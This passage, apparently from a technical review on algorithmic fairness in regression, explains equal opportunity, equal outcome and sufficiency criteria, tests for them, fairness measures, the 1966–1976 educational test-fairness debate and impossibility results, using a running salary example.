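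They then repeated the comparison on the crime data for American communities, with the share of Black residents as the sensitive attribute. Over 20 random splits of the data, the randomized neural network again did better on the test than the deterministic one. Randomization did not help a linear model, which could only add independent noise to an already unfair prediction, whereas a neural network can vary the noise with group and features.

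### Reweighting the training data

Xi and Yu change the training data instead of the model. Their method, FairReweighing, gives each person a weight that makes group and recorded value independent in the weighted data:

weight = p(a) × p(y) / p(a, y).

A developer has to estimate these densities from the data. In the salary example, someone who earns 60 gets a weight of about 2.7 in group 1, where such salaries are rare, and 0.6 in group 2. Both groups then have the same weighted distribution of salaries. Group membership no longer helps predict salary from the signal, and the best straight line for the weighted data is the signal-only rule.

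Xi and Yu prove that their method guarantees equal opportunity in the training data if a conditional independence assumption holds. They report that it improved equal opportunity more than competing methods on synthetic and real data, while keeping accuracy high. The method works with any type of regression model and with continuous attributes such as age.

The result depends largely on the independence assumption. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024) shows that balancing data preserves equal opportunity if the relevant features already satisfy it, which is weaker than showing that balancing creates it. In the example with unequally noisy signals, salaries already have the same distribution in both groups, so balancing gives every data point a weight of 1 and the best predictor violates equal opportunity as much as before.

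### Is there a formula for the best predictor?

The most accurate predictor that satisfies equal outcome averages the groups' best predictions at equal ranks. Nobody appears to have published a comparable formula for equal opportunity with continuous recorded values, but exact solutions exist for special cases, such as linear predictors with jointly normal data.

Equal opportunity is hard to satisfy in regression partly because the recorded value is unknown when the model makes a prediction. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) derives a formula for a condition that compares people with the same value of another variable, *V*. Among these people, those with the same rank in their groups get the same prediction. Using the formula for equal opportunity would mean replacing *V* with salary, but then the model would need each person's salary in order to predict it.

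The equal-outcome formula also relies on the best predictor containing all the relevant information. Under equal opportunity, a model may need other details of the features, because it has to match entire distributions at each recorded value. Del Barrio and colleagues present a formula for the increase in prediction error that is exact for equal outcome but gives only a lower bound for other fairness conditions. *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (2020) derives the equal-outcome result but leaves the corresponding problem open for some other definitions of fairness.

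Recent work has mostly extended the results for equal outcome. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) shows that a developer can train the best ordinary regression first and correct it afterwards without losing optimality. *OT-FairBoost* (Shilova, Sakho and colleagues, 2026) defines equal opportunity only for classifiers, although its training method also covers regression under equal outcome. *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness With Equalized Odds Constraint* (Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund, 2025) obtains formulas under certain constraints, but for the approximate problem of transforming data before a prediction task while allowing a small dependence on the sensitive attribute.

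The research is also fragmented. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) states that its authors know of no version of equalized odds for regression, although Romano and colleagues had published a method for training regression models to satisfy equalized odds five years earlier.

A developer can still approximate the best predictor numerically by dividing features, recorded values and predictions into bins. The unknowns are the probabilities of making each prediction for each combination of group and features. Expected loss and the fairness conditions are linear in these probabilities, so finding the best predictor is a linear program, as with yes-or-no decisions. But two groups, 1,000 combinations of features and 40 possible predictions require 80,000 probabilities, and the solution may be little better than predicting the same value for everybody.

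## How equal opportunity is measured and tested on data

An auditor sees only a sample of people, so a fair model can look unfair by chance. A statistical test limits the *false-alarm rate*, which is the probability of finding a violation when there is none. Auditors often accept a rate of 5 per cent. The test's *power* is the probability of finding a violation that exists.

### Shuffling group labels

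An auditor can test equal outcome by comparing the two groups' predictions with a permutation test. Gursoy and Kakadiaris use the same test to compare errors. The auditor measures the difference between the groups, for example as a KS distance, and reports a violation if at most 5 per cent of shuffles of the group labels produce a difference at least as large. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the test's false-alarm rate holds for any distribution and sample size.

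The same method can test equal opportunity when the labels are yes-or-no. The auditor shuffles group membership only among people with the same recorded label, so borrowers who repaid swap groups only with other borrowers who repaid.

With salaries, people can swap only with others who earn exactly the same. If every salary is different, no swaps are possible and the test can't detect a violation. Rounding pay to the dollar creates some matches. In the salary example, groups of 100 then contain on average 0.2 pairs of people from different groups with the same salary, groups of 1,000 contain 22, and groups of 10,000 contain about 2,200. A large payroll can supply enough exact matches this way, but recording pay to the cent leaves only a hundredth as many, and a continuous value leaves none. Without enough exact matches, the auditor has to compare people with similar values. The test for error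 parity avoids this problem because it does not hold recorded values fixed.

### Why no test works for every continuous distribution

Shah and Peters (2019) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that comparing people with similar values always requires an assumption. If a test has a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent for every distribution in which recorded values are continuous and equal opportunity holds, its power is at most 5 per cent against every violation, however large the sample. An auditor could do as well by ignoring the data and reporting a violation at random 5 per cent of the time.

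The proof uses the fact that a continuous number has unlimited digits. The best predictor in the salary example violates equal opportunity by 5 at every salary. We can change each recorded salary by less than a thousandth of a cent so that its last digits encode the person's group. The exact salary then reveals the group, so the prediction adds no information about the group and equal opportunity holds exactly. But the altered data look almost identical to the original, so a test that usually reports a violation in the original data will usually report a false one in the altered data.

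Angelopoulos and colleagues give a shorter proof for tests whose guarantee also covers finite populations. It can be illustrated with a register of a billion people from the salary example, no two of whom earn exactly the same. Each salary in the register belongs to one person, with one group and one prediction, so equal opportunity holds trivially. If an auditor draws 1,000 people from the register with replacement, the sample looks like one from the original population unless the same person comes up twice, which has a probability of about 0.0005. The test may report a violation in the register at most 5 per cent of the time, so its power in the original population is at most 5.05 per cent. A larger register brings this bound as close to 5 per cent as desired.

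### Tests with weaker guarantees

Most practical tests have a weaker guarantee. For any particular distribution, their false-alarm rate eventually falls to 5 per cent or below as the sample grows, but no single sample size is large enough for every distribution. The t-test of whether an average is zero has only this guarantee, but with enough data it still detects any nonzero average.

Sutherland (2026) shows in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* that no test of conditional independence can do the same. Every test with the weaker guarantee detects some violations barely more than 5 per cent of the time, even with unlimited data. Papers from 2011 and 2012 claimed results that would contradict this, but their proofs contained errors.

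The weaker guarantee still allows useful tests. Sutherland constructs one whose power, as the sample grows, eventually exceeds 5 per cent for every violation and approaches 100 per cent for violations above a chosen size. For a violation half that size, the power approaches 52.5 per cent. If an auditor lowered the threshold as the sample grew, so that the test eventually detected every violation, there would be some distribution that satisfies equal opportunity but that the test would almost certainly flag at some arbitrarily large sample sizes.

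### Wide bins and narrow bins

The simplest way to compare people with similar salaries is to sort them into salary bins. The table shows the results for 1,000 people in each group under the signal-only rule, which satisfies equal opportunity. The apparent gap is the expected difference between the groups' average predictions within a bin, and the margin of error is for 95 per cent confidence.

| Salaries in the bin | People per group | Apparent gap | Margin of error |
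|---|---|---|---|
| $35,000 to $55,000 | 625 | $1,600 | ±$700 |
| $40,000 to $50,000 | 341 | $440 | ±$900 |
| $42,500 to $47,500 | 175 | $120 | ±$1,200 |
| $44,500 to $45,500 | 35 | $5 | ±$2,600 |
| $44,950 to $45,050 | 3 or 4 | under $1 | ±$8,200 |

As with the bins discussed earlier, a wide bin makes a fair model appear to favour the higher-paid group. The narrowest bin avoids this problem, but its margin of error is larger than the best predictor's $5,000 violation.

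More data can make a wide bin more misleading. With 100,000 people in each group, the margin of error for the $40,000 to $50,000 bin falls to about $90 while the apparent gap stays at $440, so a fair model looks clearly unfair. Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020) found the same problem in the incorrect proof from 2012, which assumed that two quantities that are independent at each value remain independent after averaging over a bin.

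Bins therefore have to become narrower as the sample grows. In *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing*, Neykov and colleagues calculate how small a violation a binned test can detect if distributions change smoothly with the recorded value. When group and prediction each take only a few values, the smallest violation that a test can reliably detect is proportional to n^(−2/5), where *n* is the sample size. Detecting a violation a quarter as large therefore requires 32 times as many people, whereas an ordinary comparison of two averages would require 16 times as many.

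### Shuffling within narrow bins

An auditor can also shuffle group labels within each bin and combine the evidence from all the bins. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, limit the extra false alarms this causes. They assume that a small change in the recorded value causes only a small change in the distribution of predictions and in the mix of groups. If both change by at most *L* per unit, measured by total variation, and no bin is wider than *h*, the false-alarm rate rises by at most

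4 × n × L² × h².

For the signal-only rule, the distribution of predictions changes by up to 4 percentage points per $1,000 of salary, and the mix of groups by up to 2.5 points. Replacing L² with the product of these two rates gives a limit on how much the false-alarm rate could rise with 2,000 people. The limit is 8 percentage points with bins $100 wide and 2 points with bins $50 wide.

Such bins contain very few people, but this matters less than it seems. Chen and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, even bins of two people reduce power by at most a constant factor. One version of their test works like a series of bets:

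1. Sort everyone by recorded salary and pair each person with a neighbour.
2. In every pair with one person from each group, bet that the member of group 2 has the higher prediction.
3. Count the winning bets. If the model satisfies equal opportunity, about half should win.

In the salary example with 1,000 people in each group, about 400 pairs contain one person from each group. With the best predictor, 76 per cent of the bets win, far outside the margin of about 45 to 55 per cent.

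The auditor still has to choose good bets. In the example with unequally noisy signals, group 2 gets higher average predictions than group 1 above 45 and lower ones below. Always betting on group 2 would win only half the time, while betting on group 2 above 45 and on group 1 below would win 64 per cent of the time.

### Tests based on regression

Shah and Peters propose a test that needs no bins, which they call the *generalised covariance measure*. To test equal opportunity with it, an auditor would do the following:

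1. Fit a curve that estimates the model's average prediction at each recorded salary, ignoring group.
2. Fit a second curve that estimates the share of people in group 2 at each salary.
3. For each person, multiply the errors of the two curves, and average the products.

If equal opportunity holds and the curves are accurate, the average should be close to zero. For the best predictor in the salary example, it is about 1. The false-alarm rate approaches the intended level if the product of the two curves' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n and some milder conditions hold. Many regression methods can achieve this when the true curves are reasonably smooth.

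However, the products can average zero even when equal opportunity is violated. In the example with unequally noisy signals, they are positive on average above 45 and negative below, so they cancel out. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar failure in a more flexible test, which gives greater weight to pairs of people with similar recorded values. The auditor has to choose how similar the values should be, which brings back the binning problem. Allowing large differences mixes violations in opposite directions, while allowing only small ones leaves too little data.

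Errors in the fitted curves also cause false alarms. In two simulations by He and colleagues, tests designed for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent had rates of 21 and 10 per cent. If both curves are wrong at the same recorded values, their errors can create an apparent link between prediction and group. Collecting more test data without improving the curves makes this worse, because the test becomes sensitive enough to detect these errors. Choosing the neighbourhood that gives the strongest signal can also increase false alarms, because that signal may come from the same errors.

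### What an auditor has to assume

In most cases, the auditor must assume that people with similar recorded values are comparable. For the shuffling test, either the distribution of predictions or the mix of groups must change slowly with the recorded value. Chen and colleagues' limit on false alarms depends on the product of these two changes, so there are no extra false alarms if one of them is zero within each bin.

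It is usually plausible that the proportion of women changes gradually with salary, but not always. If an employer pays every nurse on a certain grade $45,210 and every technician $45,190, the proportion could change sharply over $20. Data alone cannot rule out every such jump, because some could occur over salary differences too small for the sample to reveal.

An auditor who knows the exact mix of groups at each salary doesn't need smoothness. The auditor can draw the artificial groups of Romano and colleagues from the correct distribution, which makes the test valid. Census or tax records might approximate that mix well if they cover the same population as the model.

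### Measuring the size of a violation

Several measures estimate how far a model is from equal opportunity. Two of them, from Steinberg and colleagues, use classifiers that predict a person's group. The first classifier is given only the recorded value, and the second is also given the model's prediction. If the second is more accurate, the model's prediction contains information about group that the recorded value does not.

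Consider someone who earns 50 in the salary example. From the salary alone, the probability that this person belongs to group 2 is 62 per cent, or odds of 1.65 to 1. If the best predictor also gives a prediction of 50, the probability rises to 73 per cent, or odds of 2.72 to 1. The *classifier ratio* divides the second odds by the first, which gives 1.65 here, and averages the result over everyone:

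average of (odds of group 2 given Ŷ and Y) / (odds of group 2 given Y).

By Bayes' theorem, each person's ratio is how many times as common their prediction is in group 2 as in group 1, among people with the same recorded value. A fair model therefore has a ratio of 1, not 0. For the best predictor, the average is about 1.9. The measure has no upper limit, and one person whose ratio has a tiny denominator can dominate the average.

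The second measure is the *conditional mutual information* that Xu used for the trade-off between fairness and utility. To estimate it, Steinberg and colleagues take the probability that each classifier gives to a person's actual group and compute

average of log [P(actual group given Ŷ and Y) / P(actual group given Y)].

Steinberg and colleagues then divide the result by the uncertainty about group that remains once the recorded value is known. A score of 0 means that equal opportunity holds, and 1 means that the prediction and recorded value together always reveal the group. The best predictor scores about 0.15. In a simulation with 1,000 people, they made predictions more variable in one group without changing the average prediction in either group, and the score rose from about 0 to 0.32.

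*Maximal correlation*, also called the Rényi or Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi coefficient, is the largest ordinary correlation that transforming two quantities can produce. In *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019) proposed using it as both a fairness measure and a training penalty. It also works for continuous attributes such as age.

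Suppose predictions for people with the same salary average 50 in two groups of equal size, with standard deviations of 10 and 15. The ordinary correlation between prediction and group is zero. But the squared distance of the prediction from 50 has a correlation with group of about 0.25, so the maximal correlation is at least that high. Equal opportunity holds if the maximal correlation is zero at every recorded value. In the salary example, the best predictor has a maximal correlation of about 0.45 among people who earn 45.

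| Measure | Value for a fair model | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier ratio | 1 | No limit |
| Normalised conditional mutual information | 0 | 1 |
| Maximal correlation at each recorded value | 0 | 1 |

None of these measures shows how large the gap between groups is in money. A model that predicted $45,000.00 for everyone in group 1 and $45,000.01 for everyone in group 2 would score 1 on both mutual information and maximal correlation, because the one-cent difference reveals each person's group. The average gap at equal salaries is easier to interpret, although it misses differences in spread.

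An auditor has to estimate the exact values in these definitions from data. A weak classifier may miss a real difference, and Steinberg and colleagues warn that this is hard to distinguish from a fair model. Maximal correlation can instead be overestimated. If every prediction in a sample is different, some function of the predictions matches the groups perfectly, so the estimate is always 1 unless the auditor restricts the functions allowed. Sutherland notes that no estimator of conditional dependence can be reliable at the same sample size for all continuous distributions, because such an estimator would provide a test that Shah and Peters proved impossible.

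### When the measures disagree

Even measures built from the same classifiers can disagree. Steinberg and colleagues trained models on the crime data with increasing penalties for unfairness. The models appeared to satisfy equal opportunity at a weaker penalty when measured by the classifier ratio than when measured by mutual information. They explain that unfairness towards one group can cancel out unfairness towards the other in the average ratio. This could not happen with exact probabilities, because the average ratio would exceed 1 whenever equal opportunity failed, so errors in the classifiers probably contributed.

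Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2024) compared measures more systematically in *On the Consistency of Fairness Measurement Methods for Regression Tasks*. They trained 22 models, including random forests and neural networks, on each of three tasks. The tasks were to predict law students' grades, violent crime in American communities and insurance costs. They defined groups by race in the first two tasks and by gender in the third. For each task, they calculated how strongly the models' scores on different measures were correlated.

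| Measures compared | Law students | Crime | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity: classifier ratio and maximal correlation | 0.83 | 0.50 | −0.31 |
| Equal outcome: methods of Agarwal and colleagues and of Chzhen and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Equal outcome: classifier ratio and maximal correlation | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.25 |

The two measures of equal opportunity agreed fairly well for law students but not for insurance, where models that looked fairer on one tended to look less fair on the other. Rank correlations showed a similar pattern, at 0.86, 0.64 and −0.17. The close agreement in the second row is unsurprising, because both methods compare the groups' distribution functions.

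The negative correlations for insurance are weak evidence of real conflict. With 22 models, a correlation is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level only if it is above about 0.42 or below about −0.42. If all the models treated men and women almost equally, the differences between the models' scores would be mostly estimation error. The classifier ratio is also hard to interpret in a correlation, because a fair model scores 1 and estimates can fall on either side. A model with a ratio of 0.8 may be less fair than one with a ratio of 1, but in a simple correlation the lower number counts as fairer. Almajed and colleagues do not say whether they adjusted for this.

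The disagreement still matters to developers, who often judge a method by how much it improves a single score. Almajed and colleagues recommend using several measures, but this helps only if the measures can detect different kinds of violation. For instance, both the generalised covariance measure and the group penalty from Berk and colleagues miss the violation in the example with unequally noisy signals.

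## Whether the two principles can hold together

None of the useful models in the salary example satisfies both principles. The equal-outcome correction favours group 1 among people who earn the same, and the rule that uses only the signal gives group 2 higher predictions on average. In general, whether a useful model can satisfy both depends on how many values *Y* can take and how its distribution differs between the groups. Researchers in educational testing found similar conflicts half a century ago, starting from continuous scores.

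### The test-fairness debate of 1966 to 1976

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by US employers and by universities that received federal money, which drew attention to the tests they used. In *Test Bias*, Cleary (1966) proposed that a test is biased for a group if predictions based on it are consistently too high or too low for that group's members. To check this, a researcher fits a separate line for each group to predict college grades from test scores. If the lines coincide, students with the same score get the same grades on average, whatever their group, which is sufficiency for averages.

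Cleary studied Black and white students at three integrated colleges and found little evidence that SAT scores were biased in this sense. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) adds that later, larger studies found the scores overpredicted Black students' grades.

Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that selection can be unfair even if the same line predicts performance in both groups. Cole works through such a case in *Bias in Selection*. There are 100 places for 100 minority and 400 majority applicants. One line predicts performance for both groups, but minority applicants have lower average scores. About 31 per cent of them could succeed, compared with 50 per cent of majority applicants.

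| Selection rule | Minority applicants selected | Majority applicants selected |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted performance (Cleary) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Selection rates proportional to success rates (Thorndike) | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Equal chances for people who could succeed (Cole) | 16.4% | 20.9% |
| Equal selection rates | 20% | 20% |

Selecting on predicted performance admits only about a tenth of the minority applicants who could succeed, but more than a third of the majority applicants who could. Selecting with an imperfect test always excludes some people who would have done well. Camilli (2006), in *Test fairness*, explains that as the test gets less accurate, these mistakes become more common in the lower-scoring group. Cole proposed true-positive parity as a remedy in 1973, more than 40 years before Hardt and colleagues.

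### Darlington's four criteria

Also in 1971, Richard Darlington made the competing definitions easier to compare by writing each one as a correlation between group and score. Here r(A, Y) is the correlation between group *A* and recorded value *Y*, and the test score is the prediction *Ŷ*. The table shows what each definition requires when r(A, Y) is 0.2 and r(Ŷ, Y) is 0.5.

| Criterion | Required r(A, Ŷ) | Value here | Modern counterpart |
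|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary's | r(A, Y) / r(Ŷ, Y) | 0.4 | Sufficiency |
| Thorndike's | r(A, Y) | 0.2 | None in common use |
| No link between group and score at equal recorded values | r(A, Y) × r(Ŷ, Y) | 0.1 | Separation |
| No link between group and score at all | 0 | 0 | Independence |

The modern counterparts match exactly only if all three quantities are jointly normal, which requires a numerical attribute such as age. With two groups, correlations reflect differences in averages but not in spread.

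Each criterion except the last requires a different kind of error to be uncorrelated with group. This becomes clear when all variables are measured in standard deviations, so that covariances equal correlations.

- **Predicting the recorded value from the score** leaves the residual Y − r(Ŷ, Y) × Ŷ. Its covariance with group is r(A, Y) − r(Ŷ, Y) × r(A, Ŷ), which is zero under Cleary's criterion.
- **Predicting the score from the recorded value** leaves the residual Ŷ − r(Ŷ, Y) × Y. Its covariance with group is r(A, Ŷ) − r(Ŷ, Y) × r(A, Y), which is zero under the separation criterion.
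- **Subtracting the recorded value from the score** gives Ŷ − Y. Its covariance with group is r(A, Ŷ) − r(A, Y), which is zero under Thorndike's criterion.

Hutchinson and Mitchell attribute uncorrelated errors in predicting *Y* to the separation criterion, but algebraically these errors belong to Cleary's criterion. Thorndike's criterion is close to the condition of equal average errors, except that it first puts scores and recorded values on the same scale.

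Cleary's criterion allows a less accurate test to correlate more strongly with group, while separation requires it to correlate less strongly. If r(Ŷ, Y) fell below 0.2 in the example, no score could meet Cleary's criterion, because r(A, Ŷ) would have to exceed 1. The value of r(A, Ŷ) that Thorndike's criterion requires is always the geometric mean of the values required by Cleary's criterion and separation. Darlington doubted that this middle value would please anyone, since specialists in testing rarely settle on a definition by compromise.

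For jointly normal data, the formulas show that separation and independence require the same correlation between A and Ŷ only if r(A, Y) or r(Ŷ, Y) is zero. So if group and recorded value are correlated, no informative prediction can satisfy both principles.

### One test, two opposite verdicts

A score can appear biased against either group, depending on which quantity the researcher holds fixed. Suppose a model for the salary example gives the group mean only half the weight it has in the best predictor:

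Ŷ = 0.5 × signal + 0.25 × group mean.

Members of group 1 earn 2.5 less on average than others with the same prediction, so the model seems too generous to them. But their predictions are also 2.5 lower than those of others with the same salary, which makes the model seem too harsh. Borsboom and colleagues describe how this can happen with ability tests. Because the majority's regression line overpredicts minority performance, researchers have often concluded that tests favour minority groups. Predicting test scores from performance in the same data could lead to the opposite conclusion.

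Borsboom and colleagues think that researchers should compare people of equal ability. They cite Roger Millsap's proof that if groups differ in ability, then apart from unusual cases, a test cannot both measure ability the same way in every group and satisfy Cleary's criterion. If the groups differ in average ability but not in the spread of ability, adding questions that are biased against the lower-scoring group can make a test satisfy the criterion. The best predictor in the salary example is similar. It starts with a signal that treats equal earners alike, then adds a term that lowers predictions for group 1.

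### Why the debate ended

In March 1976, the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to fair selection. In the lead article, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered full separation for yes-or-no decisions, along with many other criteria. Research on such fairness criteria largely stopped after that.

The criteria conflicted, and statistics could not show which one to choose. Robert Linn pointed out that each model of fairness involved value judgments that researchers needed to discuss openly. Petersen and Novick wanted to replace the criteria with a calculation of expected utility, which could include the social benefit of reducing disadvantage. In 2001, Cole wrote that decades of research had produced no analysis that could settle whether a test was fair, and that experts and the public often disagreed about what fairness meant.

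Cleary's approach remained part of professional practice. Under the 1999 edition of the main American testing standards, which Camilli reprints in part, researchers who study differences in prediction should fit a separate regression equation for each group or include group membership as a variable in the analysis.

Equal outcome was used for a shorter time. In 1981, the US Employment Service began to convert each person's test score to a percentile within their own ethnic group. Percentiles have the same distribution in every group, so this "race-norming" made scores independent of group in much the same way as the equal-rank correction for predicted salaries. Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

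### Why two recorded values force a choice

For yes-or-no labels, the conflict between independence and separation follows from one line of algebra. Let p_a be the share of group *a* with Y = 1. Choose any threshold *t*, and let r₁ and r₀ be the chances of a prediction above *t* for people with Y = 1 and Y = 0. Under separation, these chances are the same in both groups, so

P(Ŷ > t | A = a) = r₀ + p_a × (r₁ − r₀).

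The difference between the groups is therefore

(p₁ − p₂) × (r₁ − r₀).

Independence requires this product to be zero. If the groups have different shares of positive labels, r₁ must equal r₀ at every threshold, so the predictions contain no information about the label. McNamara's formula for the gap in acceptance rates, used in the discussion of merit, is the same equation for yes-or-no predictions.

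### How three recorded values can avoid it

*Classification* notes that the result fails when *Y* can take more than two values. Suppose people have low, middle or high recorded values, and a model gives each person a favourable or unfavourable prediction.

| Recorded value | Share of group 1 | Share of group 2 | Chance of a favourable prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Middle | 60% | 20% | 50% |
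| High | 20% | 40% | 80% |

The chance depends only on the recorded value, so separation holds. The overall chances are

- group 1: 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.5
- group 2: 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5

Independence also holds, even though the groups differ and people with high values are four times as likely to get a favourable prediction as people with low values. Group 2 has more people with high values and more with low values, and these two differences cancel out in its overall rate of favourable predictions.

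In general, if r(y) is the chance of a favourable prediction at recorded value *y*, both principles hold when

Σ_y r(y) × [P(Y = y | A = 1) − P(Y = y | A = 2)] = 0.

With two recorded values, the differences in brackets are equal and opposite, so the chances must be equal. A third value allows a useful solution, though not necessarily a good one. If the shares in group 2 were 20, 20 and 60 per cent, people with middle and high values would need the same chance, so the model could only distinguish people with low values from everyone else.

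### When the conflict returns for continuous values

A continuous *Y* allows even more formal solutions, but they can be absurd. In the salary example, group 2's salaries have the same distribution as group 1's, shifted up by $10,000. A model given each person's salary could output only the amount above the last multiple of $10,000, so salaries of $43,000 and $53,000 would both produce a prediction of $3,000. This model satisfies separation because its output depends only on salary. It also satisfies independence because adding exactly $10,000 to a salary does not change the output, but its predictions do not distinguish low earners from high earners.

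A more sensible model cannot satisfy both principles if its chance of predicting above some threshold rises with salary. A larger share of group 2 than of group 1 earns above any given salary. Under equal opportunity, predictions for group 2 would therefore exceed the threshold more often, which violates equal outcome. To satisfy both principles, an informative model would sometimes have to give higher earners a lower chance of a high prediction.

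The cancellation in the three-value example might suggest that a sensible model could succeed when average salaries are the same. But for one common kind of model, both principles can hold only if the entire distributions of recorded values are the same. Suppose

Ŷ = Y + noise,

where the noise is normal with variance σ² > 0 and independent of both recorded value and group. Separation holds automatically. For independence, consider the *characteristic function*, E[e^(isY)], where *i* is the square root of −1 and *s* is any real number. This function determines a distribution completely, and adding independent noise multiplies it by the characteristic function of the noise:

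E[e^(isŶ) | A = a] = E[e^(isY) | A = a] × e^(−σ²s²/2).

Under independence, the left side is the same in both groups. The last factor is never zero, so dividing by it shows that E[e^(isY) | A = a] is also the same in both groups for every *s*. The groups therefore have the same distribution of recorded values.

For example, suppose recorded values average 50 in both groups, with standard deviations of 10 and 15. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 50 gives predictions with standard deviations of 51.0 and 52.2. More noise would bring these figures closer together but never make them equal. The argument also applies to rules that rescale salary before adding noise, including the signal-only rule.

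If recorded values have the same distribution in both groups, equal opportunity implies equal outcome. In the example with unequally noisy signals, the randomized rule therefore satisfies both principles, but it makes group 2's predictions as inaccurate as group 1's.

### Separation and sufficiency

Separation conflicts with sufficiency as well, and here extra recorded values do not help if every combination of group, recorded value and prediction has positive density. Under separation, someone's prediction gives no further information about their group once we know their recorded value:

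P(A = a | Y = y, Ŷ = ŷ) = P(A = a | Y = y).

Under sufficiency, the recorded value gives no further information about group once we know the prediction:

P(A = a | Y = y, Ŷ = ŷ) = P(A = a | Ŷ = ŷ).

If both principles hold, P(A = a | Y = y) = P(A = a | Ŷ = ŷ) for every pair of *y* and *ŷ*. Changing *y* while keeping *ŷ* fixed leaves the right side unchanged, so the left side must be the same for every recorded value *y*. Group and recorded value are therefore independent.

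In the salary example, group 2 makes up 62 per cent of people who earn 50 and 82 per cent of people who earn 60. Among people with a prediction of 50, separation would require these shares to stay at 62 and 82 per cent, but sufficiency would require them to be equal.

For a yes-or-no label, the best predictor always satisfies sufficiency, so it violates separation unless the groups have the same share of positive labels or some combinations never occur. For a numeric label, the best predictor guarantees only that recorded values in each group average out to the prediction. This is weaker than sufficiency, so the best predictor may sometimes satisfy separation. In the salary example, however, sufficiency holds and separation fails, because people who earn the same get predictions that differ by 5.

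Without the condition on densities, separation and sufficiency can both hold even when prediction is imperfect. *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness* (Benger and Ligett, 2025) gives an example that amounts to tossing a coin three times for each person. The coin is fair in one group and lands heads a quarter of the time in the other. The recorded value is the exact sequence of heads and tails, and the prediction is the number of heads. Separation holds because the sequence determines this number. Sufficiency holds because sequences with the same number of heads are equally likely within each group. The prediction is imperfect because, for example, a single head could have come on any of the three tosses.

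The conflict also arises only when both criteria apply to the same output. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* describes a yes-or-no classifier with equal true and false positive rates in two groups. In one group, 40 of 42 positive predictions are correct, compared with 10 of 18 in the other. If the model also reports these proportions as probabilities, its probabilities satisfy sufficiency while its decisions satisfy separation. Similarly, an employer in the salary example could use the best predictor to forecast the wage bill and the signal-only rule to set pay.

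Independence and sufficiency exclude each other under even weaker conditions. If two groups have the same distribution of predictions, and the same distribution of recorded values at each prediction, then they have the same distribution of recorded values overall. Both criteria therefore cannot hold when the overall distributions differ. This result applies to any number of possible values and requires no assumption about densities.

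### Approximate versions

Benger and Ligett measure how far a model is from each criterion with mutual information, as Xu did for separation. The three gaps are

- **independence gap:** I(A; Ŷ)
- **separation gap:** I(A; Ŷ | Y)
- **sufficiency gap:** I(A; Y | Ŷ)

Together, the prediction and the recorded value give a certain amount of information about group. We can count it by starting with the prediction and adding what the recorded value contributes, or the other way round. The total must be the same, so

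independence gap + sufficiency gap = separation gap + I(A; Y).

The data determine the last term, which measures how much the groups differ in recorded values. In the salary example, it is 0.16 bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss.

| Model | Independence gap | Separation gap | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best predictor | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Signal alone | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
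| Equal-outcome correction | 0 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| 45 for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Perfect predictions | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |

The independence and sufficiency gaps always add up to at least 0.16, so if one is below 0.16, the other must be at least the difference. The identity sets no such minimum for the sum of the independence gap and the separation gap, so both can be zero.

Benger and Ligett prove that, for variables with finitely many values, the lowest achievable sufficiency gap is a convex function of the separation gap. If the model's inputs include the group, this minimum keeps falling as the separation gap grows, until it reaches zero. Because the function is convex, a developer who starts at full sufficiency can often reduce the separation gap a lot by accepting a small sufficiency gap.

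Compared with the best predictor, the model that halves the weight of the group mean reduces the separation gap from 0.130 to 0.035 bits and raises the sufficiency gap only from 0 to 0.017. Removing the group mean completely would raise the sufficiency gap to 0.076. The compromise is much better than a linear interpolation between the other two models, although people in each group could still point to a comparison that goes against them.

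A model that is barred from using group membership cannot always achieve full sufficiency. Benger and Ligett show that it is impossible when the model's inputs contain less information about group than the recorded value does. In the salary example, the signal contains 0.08 bits of information about group and the salary contains 0.16, so banning the use of group membership makes full sufficiency impossible.

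### Equal outcome with equal group risks

Equal outcome is also incompatible with some forms of equal error. If average salaries differ between groups but average predictions do not, average errors must differ, so no model can satisfy both independence and error parity. Equal squared errors are easier to achieve, and the equal-outcome correction produces them in the salary example.

That correction uses group membership. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity*, construct a model that does without it. Each combination of features is either more common in one group or equally common in both. The rule works as follows:

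1. Compute the best prediction that ignores group membership. People whose features are equally common in both groups keep this prediction.
2. For the features that are more common in group 1, take only the excess over group 2 and rank the predictions within that excess. Do the same for the features that are more common in group 2.
3. Give each remaining person the average of the two predictions at their rank.

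The resulting predictions have the same distribution and the same risk in both groups. Risk here is the average squared distance from the best prediction that ignores group membership, not from the recorded value, so equal risk does not imply accuracy parity.

Chzhen and Schreuder consider the rule unsuitable for practical use because it requires guessing people's groups from their features. If someone in a disadvantaged group has features more typical of the other group, they get the adjustment meant for that group, which can make their disadvantage worse.

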